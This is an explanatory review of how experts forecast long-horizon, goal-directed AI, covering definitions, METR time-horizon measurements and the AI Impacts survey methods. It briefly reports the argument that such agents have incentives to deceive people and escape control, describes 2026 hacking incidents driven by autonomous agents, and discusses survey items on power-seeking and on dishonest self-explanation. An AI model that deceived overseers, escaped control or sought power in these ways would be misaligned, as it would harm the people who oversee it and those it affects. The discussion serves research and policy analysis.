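# How experts judge whether and when long-horizon, goal-directed AI will appear

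## What is being forecast and how it is defined

Expert elicitation is a set procedure for obtaining probabilities or dates from people who know a subject. Governments and engineers use it when they have too little data to calculate from, and researchers have long used it to forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the interest is in whether anybody could build an AI that pursues goals over weeks or months with little supervision, whether they would, and by when. Researchers have tried to find out through mass surveys of AI scientists, panels surveyed repeatedly, Delphi studies (surveys in several rounds, in which anonymous experts see one another's reasons and may revise their answers), estimates built up from separate premises, and reports on early signs of change. The resulting dates are decades apart, partly because experts disagree about AI and partly because study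 designers asked different questions. Most of them asked about something easier to specify than goal-directed AI, such as machines that outperform human workers.

### Goal-directedness and long-horizon planning

Suppose a user asks an AI system when a company's accounts are due. The system completes the task by giving a date. If a manager instead asks it to move the accounts to new software within three months, the system has to order the steps, ask colleagues for access, change the plan in week five when the old records turn out to contain duplicates, and deliver a working result.

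The migration calls for an AI system that is goal-directed and can plan over a long horizon. A goal-directed system selects its actions because they bring about an outcome, and changes them when circumstances change. A script that runs through a fixed list of migration steps serves its programmer's goal, but it is not goal-directed in this sense, because it carries on or crashes when it meets the duplicates. Long-horizon planning means choosing present actions for results that need many steps or a long time to reach. A system can have either property without much of the other. A chess program is goal-directed within a game that lasts an hour, and a chatbot can run for a year without planning past its next reply. Both definitions apply wherever the goal comes from, so a system that takes its goal from a manager still counts.

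The best-known attempt to define long-horizon, goal-directed AI is a policy paper in *Science*, *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024). In it, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer plans it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. They argue that such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, because people who can interrupt it can stop it from reaching its goal. They think tests would probably miss this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent, and conclude that developers should not be permitted to build one.

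The words "sufficiently capable" matter because the definition picks out a kind of algorithm without setting a level of skill. A weak long-term planning agent could already exist, so a forecast needs a threshold that the definition does not supply. A workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also found no consensus on what an "agent" is and treated agency as a matter of degree. In its account, systems are more agentic as they pursue more complex goals, operate in more complex environments, plan and adapt more independently, and act directly on the world.

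### Whether and when

Plausibility and timing are separate questions, and plausibility depends on both whether such an AI is technically feasible and whether firms would use it. One forecaster might think an AI could run the three-month migration but expect firms to keep a human in charge because of liability. Another might expect firms to pay a lot for such an AI but think present methods will never produce one. Both would give a low probability, but testing their reasons requires different evidence. A forecaster can also be nearly certain that such systems are possible and have no idea which decade they will appear in.

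A forecast of when AI will appear can refer to different stages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American policy research organisation RAND, separates the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that developed it, from its wide deployment and from its measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. The gap between stages can be long. Factories in the United States took two to four decades to turn electricity into sector-wide productivity gains. ChatGPT, however, had 100 million users within two months, so past delays may be a poor guide.

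### What the studies ask about instead

Five targets recur. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the full automation of labour (FAOL). The Forecasting Research Institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts and skilled forecasters, as reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument about risk centres on APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures a "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes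 with a 50% success rate.

| Target | What it requires | Does it require autonomous pursuit of goals? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Not stated. "Every task" would include running long projects |
| FAOL | For every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | Not stated, though many occupations consist of long projects |
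| LEAP's AGI | A commercial system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | No. The remaining 10% of tasks could be the ones that need long planning |
| APS system | AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, makes and carries out plans towards objectives, and understands what gaining or losing power would mean for those plans | Yes, by definition |
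| METR's time horizon | A given success rate, such as 50% or 80%, on software tasks of a given length | No. A tester sets each task and its success condition |

Only Carlsmith's forecast target explicitly includes goal pursuit. Sarma and colleagues say that their review's definition of AGI stresses measurable task performance "rather than autonomous goal-pursuit". They list autonomous goal-pursuit as a rival definition, and a demanding one, since it covers systems that both formulate and pursue their own goals. They also note that a system could pass an economic test of AGI and still lack the autonomy that worries safety researchers.

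HLMI and FAOL probably imply the ability to plan over long periods, since it would be odd if machines did every human job better than people but could not complete a three-month project. They do not imply that anyone has built a system that uses this ability with nobody in charge. An AI could also plan competently for months in a narrow field, such as computer intrusion, long before machines are better than nurses and plumbers. A late date for HLMI is therefore weak evidence that long-horizon, goal-directed AI will arrive late.

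Even the proxies are defined inconsistently. Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI in one place as machines outperforming humans at every task, and in another as systems that match or beat an ordinary person in most jobs. The second definition is much weaker and comes from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Sarma and colleagues also write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, whereas AI Impacts tells its respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers checked and revised it. Read literally, HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same condition, yet respondents put FAOL decades later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's post, the main text compares AI with the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote compares it with "the top human performance".

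### Where systems stand now

METR's time horizon is the proxy with the most data behind it, and people often take it for a direct measure of how long an AI can work alone. It is something else. METR collects software tasks, records or estimates how long skilled people need for each, and lets AI models attempt them. For each model it then fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

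$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *b* sets how steeply success falls off, and *h* is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives a 50% chance of success when *t* equals *h*. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the formula gives an 80% chance. Both horizons are measured in human time, and the model itself may finish in minutes. A long task can also need little planning. Translating a 300-page manual takes a person weeks but requires hardly any thinking far ahead.

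Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the frontier horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached nearly five hours, according to Sarma and colleagues. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its running page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the set of tasks it used.

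Time horizons are harder to measure for long tasks, partly because it is expensive to have people attempt them. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting the attempts at which people failed raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. This is one person's check, with code written mostly by AI, but it fits what the statistician William Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Using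 228 tasks and 26 AI models, he showed that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Growth from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that those capabilities are becoming harder to measure. They added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that progress stayed exponential on some capabilities, but that models were weaker on tasks where a computer could not check the answer. METR asked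 models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

Figures from inside AI companies also suggest that time horizons are shorter on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The agents therefore succeed about half the time on real tasks of around two or three hours, well short of 16 hours. For 80% success, the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He finds that benchmark-based horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, but these ratios are less certain than they look, because he compares the company data with an extrapolation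 from a general capability index and adjusts OpenAI's figure himself. It is still hard to dispute that horizons are shorter on real work, since METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear finish, and much office work has neither quality. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

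A three-month project takes about 60 working days. If an AI had a 95% chance of getting through each day without a fatal mistake, and the days were independent, it would finish the project about 5% of the time; at 99% a day, it would finish about 55% of the time. These estimates are too low because real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, but most benchmarks do not isolate this adaptive part of goal-directedness. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) criticizes agent benchmarks in general for scoring reasoning, tool use and task completion together, which confuses a system's intelligence with its degree of agency.

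AI agents have also shown some of that agency outside scored tests. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), reports several high-profile hacking incidents driven by autonomous AI agents in 2026. One, in July, involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI says its own safety research has grown markedly since it responded to that incident. An agent that breaks into a computer system has to choose actions that serve a goal and get around obstacles, which fits the definition of goal-directed AI quite well. But a break-in need not take months of planning, so these incidents are poor evidence about long horizons. In ordinary research, by contrast, METR's separate study of Anthropic found human researchers still in control and most of the speed-up coming from their use of AI as an assistant, according to The Indian Express.

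### Reading a forecast of a date

A careful forecaster spreads her probability over many years instead of naming a single one. The usual summary of this probability distribution is its median, or 50% date, which is the year by which she gives the event an even chance of having happened.

LEAP's dates for AGI are easy to misread because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. The institute then asked for the year, assuming that this happens, and the experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. For a single forecaster with exactly these numbers, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it reaches 50% only around 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5%. This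 calculation is approximate for the whole panel, since the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. The conditional forecast is also skewed towards later years, with the middle half of the probability running from 11 years before the median to 15 years after it.

Most studies then combine many people's answers, and the choice between a median and a mean can move the result by decades. If five experts give 50% dates of 2030, 2035, 2045, 2070 and 2200, the median, or middle answer, is 2045. The mean is 2076, later than four of the five dates, because the 2200 answer raises it so much. If the last expert had answered "never", the mean could not be calculated, but the median would still be 2045. This is why nearly all published timelines are medians. However, a median shows little about how a group divides. If half of a panel says 2030 and the other half says 2080,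 the median is by convention the midpoint, 2055, which nobody on the panel chose.

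## Surveys that ask AI researchers for dates

In a mass survey, a research team asks hundreds or thousands of AI researchers the same questions and combines the answers into one forecast. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early one in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) around 2040–2050 and a nine-in-ten chance by 2075. Those dates look similar to the ones from the latest surveys, but they rest on a much weaker definition of HLMI than AI Impacts uses. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 took part.

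The main series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its dates for human-level AI are among its most quoted results, but it also covers risks, goals and power-seeking. AI Impacts has hardly changed the questions, so ESPAI is probably the best record of how AI researchers' opinions have changed.

### Collecting the answers

For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues set out to survey everyone who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. This gave about 21,800 names. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 1,607 did not work. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15% among people with working addresses.

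This rule stops the organisers from picking experts whose opinions they like. It also treats anybody with a recent paper as an expert, so a doctoral student with one joint publication has the same weight as the head of a laboratory, and a senior engineer who never publishes is left out. Respondents know AI research, but Grace and colleagues point out that this does not make them skilled forecasters.

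The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong opinions about risk would have no special reason to reply. In a pilot, the team offered 5% of the list $50 or an equal donation, and offered another 5% nothing. The group offered payment replied substantially more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The team also sent four reminders.

No respondent answers the whole questionnaire. The survey software assigns most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which lets AI Impacts ask about more subjects without tiring respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 gave dates for FAOL. Because the assignment is random, each group is a fair sample of those who took the survey, though not necessarily of the field.

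The survey also randomly assigns each respondent one of two formats for all the date questions. Half get the fixed-probabilities format and estimate how many years it will take for a milestone to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half get the fixed-years format and estimate the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last figure is 40 years because of a mistake in an earlier round, which AI Impacts has kept for consistency. For the HLMI question, respondents must also assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so someone who expects a world war in the 2030s should leave it out of her answer.

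Some people find these questions hard. In 2023, 206 respondents, about 7% of those who tried the date questions, gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time. This is impossible because an event that has happened by one year has also happened by any later year. The team removed those answers.

### Turning three answers into one date

Each respondent has now supplied three points. To combine people who answered in different formats, the team needs a full curve for each of them. It fits a gamma distribution, a common choice for waiting times, which has one number for its shape and one for its scale. The result, $F_i(t)$, is person *i*'s chance that the milestone is feasible within *t* years. The team then takes the average of all *N* curves:

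$$F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(t)$$

The headline date is the year in which this averaged curve reaches 50%.

Suppose three respondents have 50% dates 10, 20 and 100 years away. Let each curve be exponential, which is the simplest gamma distribution and means that the milestone, if it has not yet arrived, is equally likely to arrive in any year. For a person with a 50% date of *m* years, the curve is

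$$F_i(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/m}$$

After 23 years, the first respondent's curve has reached 80%, the second's 55% and the third's 15%. These average 50%, so the survey would report a date about 23 years away. The median of the three dates is 20 years away, and the mean is 43. If the third respondent had answered "never", her curve would stay at zero and the averaged curve would cross 50% after 29 years. Averaging curves therefore limits how far one extreme answer can move the result, but a median would remove that influence.

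Respondents who give very distant dates have more influence on the later part of the averaged curve. In the original example, the averaged curve reaches 80% after 87 years, whereas the middle respondent's curve reaches it after 46. A minority of respondents can therefore determine most of the late end of an ESPAI forecast.

Averaging the dates themselves is not useful, because AI Impacts recorded "never" as 100 million years in 2023. In the fixed-probabilities format, the mean 50% date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was about 784,000 years away, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data published by AI Impacts. Adamczewski also found problems with the gamma distributions fitted to each respondent's answers. A gamma distribution has two parameters, so it cannot in general pass through three points, and the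 fitting method sometimes ignored one point altogether. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with curves that pass through every answer, but this hardly changed the overall results.

### How the dates have moved

AI Impacts published the latest round, the 2024 survey, in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in the same six venues in 2023 and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. Removing people it had invited by mistake left 1,580. AI Impacts lists the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and calls the survey the largest at the time, although the same page gives 2,778 respondents for 2023.

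| Answers collected | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Some sources, including Portfolio, give 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 round. AI Impacts initially reported this figure, but Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in their preprint that small changes to their code and data cleaning moved it to 2060.

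In 2016, researchers put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 45 years away, in 2061. By the end of 2024, they put it 18 years away, in 2042. Nearly all of the change in the date came after 2022. The date moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, 13 years earlier over roughly the next fourteen months, during which ChatGPT came out, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024.

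The 13-year shift does not seem to be an artifact of sampling. Grace and colleagues tested it among respondents given the fixed-probabilities format and found that chance alone would very rarely produce a difference that large (*p* = 0.0001). They had also expanded the survey from two venues to six, but respondents from the original two had similar opinions to the rest.

The shift may not reflect a detailed reassessment of the technology. The questionnaire includes 39 narrower milestones. For the 32 that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of the dates moved later. Between 2016 and 2023, the dates for 15 of 18 repeated tasks moved later, even though the HLMI date moved earlier by 14 years. Researchers who expect machines to do everything much sooner should also expect them to do most individual tasks sooner. The general mood of the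 field may affect the HLMI date more than the dates for individual tasks.

A few of those tasks come closer to long-horizon work than HLMI does, because people need weeks or months for them. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in the 2023 round expected it to be feasible in 12 years for an AI to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper, and in 19 years for one to research and write such a paper. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 an AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch. They put solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away, three years later than HLMI. The two forecasts can be consistent, because a machine could outperform human mathematicians and still fail to solve a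 problem that none of them has solved.

All the answers behind the 2042 date are from December 2024, before the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 and before METR measured much longer time horizons. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded in November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic was already going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Even so, the same researchers would probably give dates earlier than 2042 today.

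A recent poll points the same way, though it is much weaker evidence. Cybernews polled 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The middle respondent expected AGI by about 2031 at the latest. More than half also thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. But Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. This definition leaves out physical work and has no cost condition. With 103 people, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points even for a random sample.

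### The gap between tasks and occupations

The ESPAI dates for HLMI and FAOL have never been less than half a century apart, although the two conditions are nearly the same. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use either forecast. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people in 2042, it is hard to think of an occupation that could not be automated until 2098.

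Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason for the gap. One possible reason is that the instruction about disruption appears before the HLMI question but not before the FAOL question, so FAOL respondents may have been allowing for wars, bans or economic collapse. This could explain part of the gap, but respondents would have to be very pessimistic for it to explain all of it. The averaged HLMI curve from 2023 reaches 80% around 2110. For disruption alone to lower the chance of automation to 50% by then, respondents would need to see a nearly 40% chance of a disruption bad enough to prevent automation for the rest of the century and beyond (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5).

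The order of the questions may matter more. Before estimating a date for FAOL, respondents estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated. They then name an occupation they think will be among the last to be automated. In 2023, the most common categories were computing and mathematics (91 answers), the sciences (77), healthcare (56) and management (49). Someone who has just thought about the job that is hardest to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. That would not show which date is better, because the later one could reflect more careful thought or the outsized influence of one vivid example.

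Respondents may also understand the questions differently than AI Impacts intended. Grace and colleagues recount that in interviews to test the wording, it seemed possible that people thought of physical work when considering occupations but not when considering tasks, or that they took FAOL to mean employers had actually replaced everybody. The blogger thezvi suggested something similar in *AI Impacts Survey*. A very late FAOL date makes sense if people expect society to reserve at least one job for humans, or expect some human somewhere to go on working. They would have to overlook the instruction to consider feasibility and not adoption, as survey respondents sometimes do.

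These explanations have different implications for long-horizon, goal-directed AI. If the extra decades come from robotics or protected jobs, they have little to do with planning, and the HLMI date is the more relevant of the two. If they come from respondents thinking about what a scientist or manager does over a year, they reflect the ability to pursue long-term goals, and the HLMI date is probably too early. AI Impacts could test the explanations by asking some respondents the HLMI question after the list of occupations, and by attaching the instruction about disruption to both questions.

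Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far their own area had moved towards human-level ability since they entered it, which gives another check on the dates. Someone who has worked for five years and thinks the field has covered a fifth of the distance would need another 20 years at that pace. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. Each projection covers only one area, though, and human-level performance in speech recognition, for example, does not bring human-level performance in everything. The projections also assume a constant pace, but 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

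### The effect of question format

The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats are two ways to elicit the same belief, and a person with consistent opinions would produce the same curve in either, but respondents' answers differ widely between them. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the fixed-years group's put it 34 years away. Since the software had divided people at random, the format must have caused nearly all of the difference. AI Impacts would have published a date of 2040 if it had used only the fixed-probabilities format, and 2057 if it had used only the fixed-years format.

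The same thing happens with particular jobs. In the raw answers about retail salespeople, Adamczewski found that the median respondent in the fixed-years format gave automation a 50% chance by 2043. Among respondents asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

Nobody has established why this happens. The years in the question may be a hint. If a questionnaire mentions 10, 20 and 50 years, a respondent could take this as the range that sensible people consider and spread her probability across it. In the other format she has to choose her own scale, and many people start with a small number of years. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate and give them equal weight, which seems reasonable, but the combined date could still be wrong.

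Researchers expected FAOL much later than HLMI in both question formats, so the format does not explain the gap. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median date for a 50% chance was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. In the fixed-years format, the median chance of arrival within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

The surveys are much stronger evidence that researchers now expect HLMI sooner than that they expect it in 2042, because a bias that stays the same from round to round cancels out when rounds are compared. Even the question format that yields later dates gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022.

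### How far researchers disagree

A single averaged curve also hides how much experts disagree. The narrow band around the curve in the ESPAI papers' charts shows only how precisely the team knows the average, though readers could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion. Opinions did not converge between 2022 and 2023, but the band narrowed because the sample grew.

Adamczewski plotted the spread of the individual curves instead. He also combined the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast, and took the median of the curves at each year, whereas AI Impacts takes the mean. On his figures, the median expert in 2023 gave a 20% chance that it would be feasible to automate all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of experts gave chances from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

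Respondents divide even more sharply on FAOL alone. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near one. When the responses are averaged, as is usual, the FAOL curve does not reach 80% until 2843, because the group near zero keeps the average low however sure the others are.

Researchers seem only partly aware of how much they disagree about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about this, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot".

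The choice between a mean and a median has a large effect on the curve, and Adamczewski has very low confidence that his choice, the median, is the better one. He picked it partly because it gives the same curve whether one combines the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. A third method, popular with forecasters, is to convert each probability to odds and take the geometric mean, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to about 5%, while the geometric result falls to 1.0%. Adamczewski could not use this method because many of the fitted ESPAI curves are so close to 0 or 1 in a given year that a single respondent would determine the combined result.

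Showing the spread is a clear improvement. Combining the two measures is harder to judge, and Adamczewski is only moderately confident about it. He combines them because a survey with two headline dates lets people choose the one they like, and he found evidence that writers report the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date. Averaging over both wordings is sensible if the gap is an effect of wording, just as AI Impacts averages over both formats. But if respondents had two different events in mind, the combined date of 2073 doesn't estimate when either would happen.

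### Who answers and who does not

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part, and about 90% did not in 2024. If researchers who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to respond, the published dates are too early, and contacting more people would not fix this. Critics have mostly raised this concern about the answers on risk, because they suspect that people who fear human extinction are more likely to fill in the survey.

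Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI survey, responds to criticism of it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She points out that recipients cannot tell from the invitation that the survey is about risk, and that few leave once they find out, since about 95% of those who answer any question finish. She also defends the response rate. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26% but predicted about 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people, and a comparable recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. This shows that ESPAI's rate is normal, but the survey could still be biased.

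Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, the same as the whole group. Such people are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on the survey because they feared extinction. This is a good answer to the charge that activists produce the risk figures, but it is a weaker defense of the dates, since enthusiasts who look forward to HLMI also have a motive to respond.

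Sceptics who deliberately skip the survey are harder to count. AI Impacts cites a tiny informal poll suggesting that they could be about 10% of non-respondents, though Grace doubts that there are so many. With a 15% response rate, the true median date would be at about the 55th percentile of the published answers if sceptics were 10% of non-respondents, they all expected very late dates, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents. This correction is small, but it depends on the assumption about the other non-respondents, which nobody has tested directly. Grace concedes that her team could do more, for example by paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the answers change.

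The differences in response rates that AI Impacts could measure suggest that, if anything, the survey would have given earlier dates if everyone had responded. People with a first degree from an Asian university were 84% as likely to respond as the average, and in 2023 they expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than others did. Women responded at 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people on the list.

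Payments and reminders can only reduce non-response among people who are invited. Staff at the leading AI companies often are not invited, because their employers publish less and less at the six venues. According to Portfolio, the ESPAI team thinks these staff are probably under-represented in the 2024 round for this reason.

The absence of frontier company staff from these surveys probably makes the dates later. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. It reports that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, academics will be judging the field from older systems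 than those company staff can see.

Company staff do not necessarily give better dates. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may already include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential, and someone whose career depends on building AGI is likely to be more optimistic than most. If company staff made up a larger share of respondents, the answers would reflect both better information and stronger optimism, and readers could not tell from the answers alone how much each had affected the dates.

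## Surveys that ask about goals, planning and power-seeking

The HLMI and FAOL dates are forecasts of what machines will be able to do. AI Impacts also asked its 2023 respondents a few questions about how AI systems will behave, which are more relevant to goal-directed AI. The answers are probably the best survey evidence on it, although they are from October 2023 and none of them is a date for when such AI will appear.

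### Traits of AI systems in 2043

AI Impacts asked roughly 660 respondents how likely it was that "at least some" state-of-the-art systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. Grace and colleagues report that 82.3% thought it likely or very likely that some systems would "find unexpected ways to achieve goals". The median respondent gave an even chance (40–60%) that some systems "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions". Only "take actions to attain power" had a median below an even chance. Respondents were far from unanimous, and no more than 55% chose "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any trait.

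A single system at a single company would satisfy "at least some", so the 82.3% is not a forecast that AI systems in general will pursue goals inventively. This also makes the answer on power more striking, since the median respondent doubted that even one leading system would try to gain power.

Answers about power-seeking depend on what respondents meant by "power". A trading system that accumulates money for its owner gains a kind of power. So does an agent that gives itself administrator rights on a computer, and agents that broke into computer systems in 2026 have arguably done something similar. A respondent thinking of a machine that prevents people from switching it off could reasonably call power-seeking unlikely, while agreeing that the milder cases will be common. The word "goals" is also ambiguous. A program that exploits a bug in a video game to raise its score has found an unexpected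 way to achieve a goal, but it may not have planned more than a few seconds ahead.

Very few respondents reported trouble with the wording. Grace and colleagues excluded between 2 and 18 answers per trait because the respondent had chosen "I don't understand". They had also tested the new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students. Such interviews are good at finding phrases that confuse people, but less good at finding phrases that people confidently interpret in different ways.

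A judgement about 2043 also leaves the date of arrival open. Suppose a respondent in 2023 is 90% sure that some system will have acquired a trait by 2043. If she thinks the trait has the same chance of appearing each year until it does, her 50% date is 2029. If she expects nothing before 2038 and spreads the 90% evenly over the following five years, her 50% date is late 2040. A trait can also disappear after it has appeared. Once it is feasible for machines to do every job, it will presumably remain feasible, but developers might see power-seeking in 2030 and train it out of their systems by 2043. A probability below 50% that systems will have a trait in 2043 therefore implies a 50% date after 2043 only if the trait persists once it appears.

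AI Impacts asked two differently worded questions about whether AI systems would explain their choices honestly, one for 2028 and one for 2043. For 2028, 912 respondents judged how likely it was that users of "typical" state-of-the-art systems would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Of these, 61% put the chance below 40%, and 20% put it above 60%. The median answer was "unlikely" for 2028 and "even chance" for 2043. Researchers may expect progress over those 15 years, but the difference could equally be due to the wording, because the 2043 question set a lower standard by asking about "at least some" systems. Honest explanation matters for long projects because a manager who cannot check every step has to rely on the system's own account of its plan.

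### Wrongly set goals and loss of control

In another 2023 question, 1,345 people rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Two were about goals. In one, a powerful AI system "has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe". In the other, misdirected systems gain so much power that people have less say in decisions. According to AI Impacts, at least a third of respondents thought every scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern. Neither goal scenario was among the five that worried people most, which ranged from worsening inequality (71%) to the spread of false information (86%).

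These percentages are not probabilities. A respondent may be extremely concerned about a catastrophe from wrong goals that they give a 2% chance, and only a little concerned about deepfakes that they are certain will spread. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data how much of a respondent's concern reflects how likely they found a scenario and how much reflects how bad they thought it would be.

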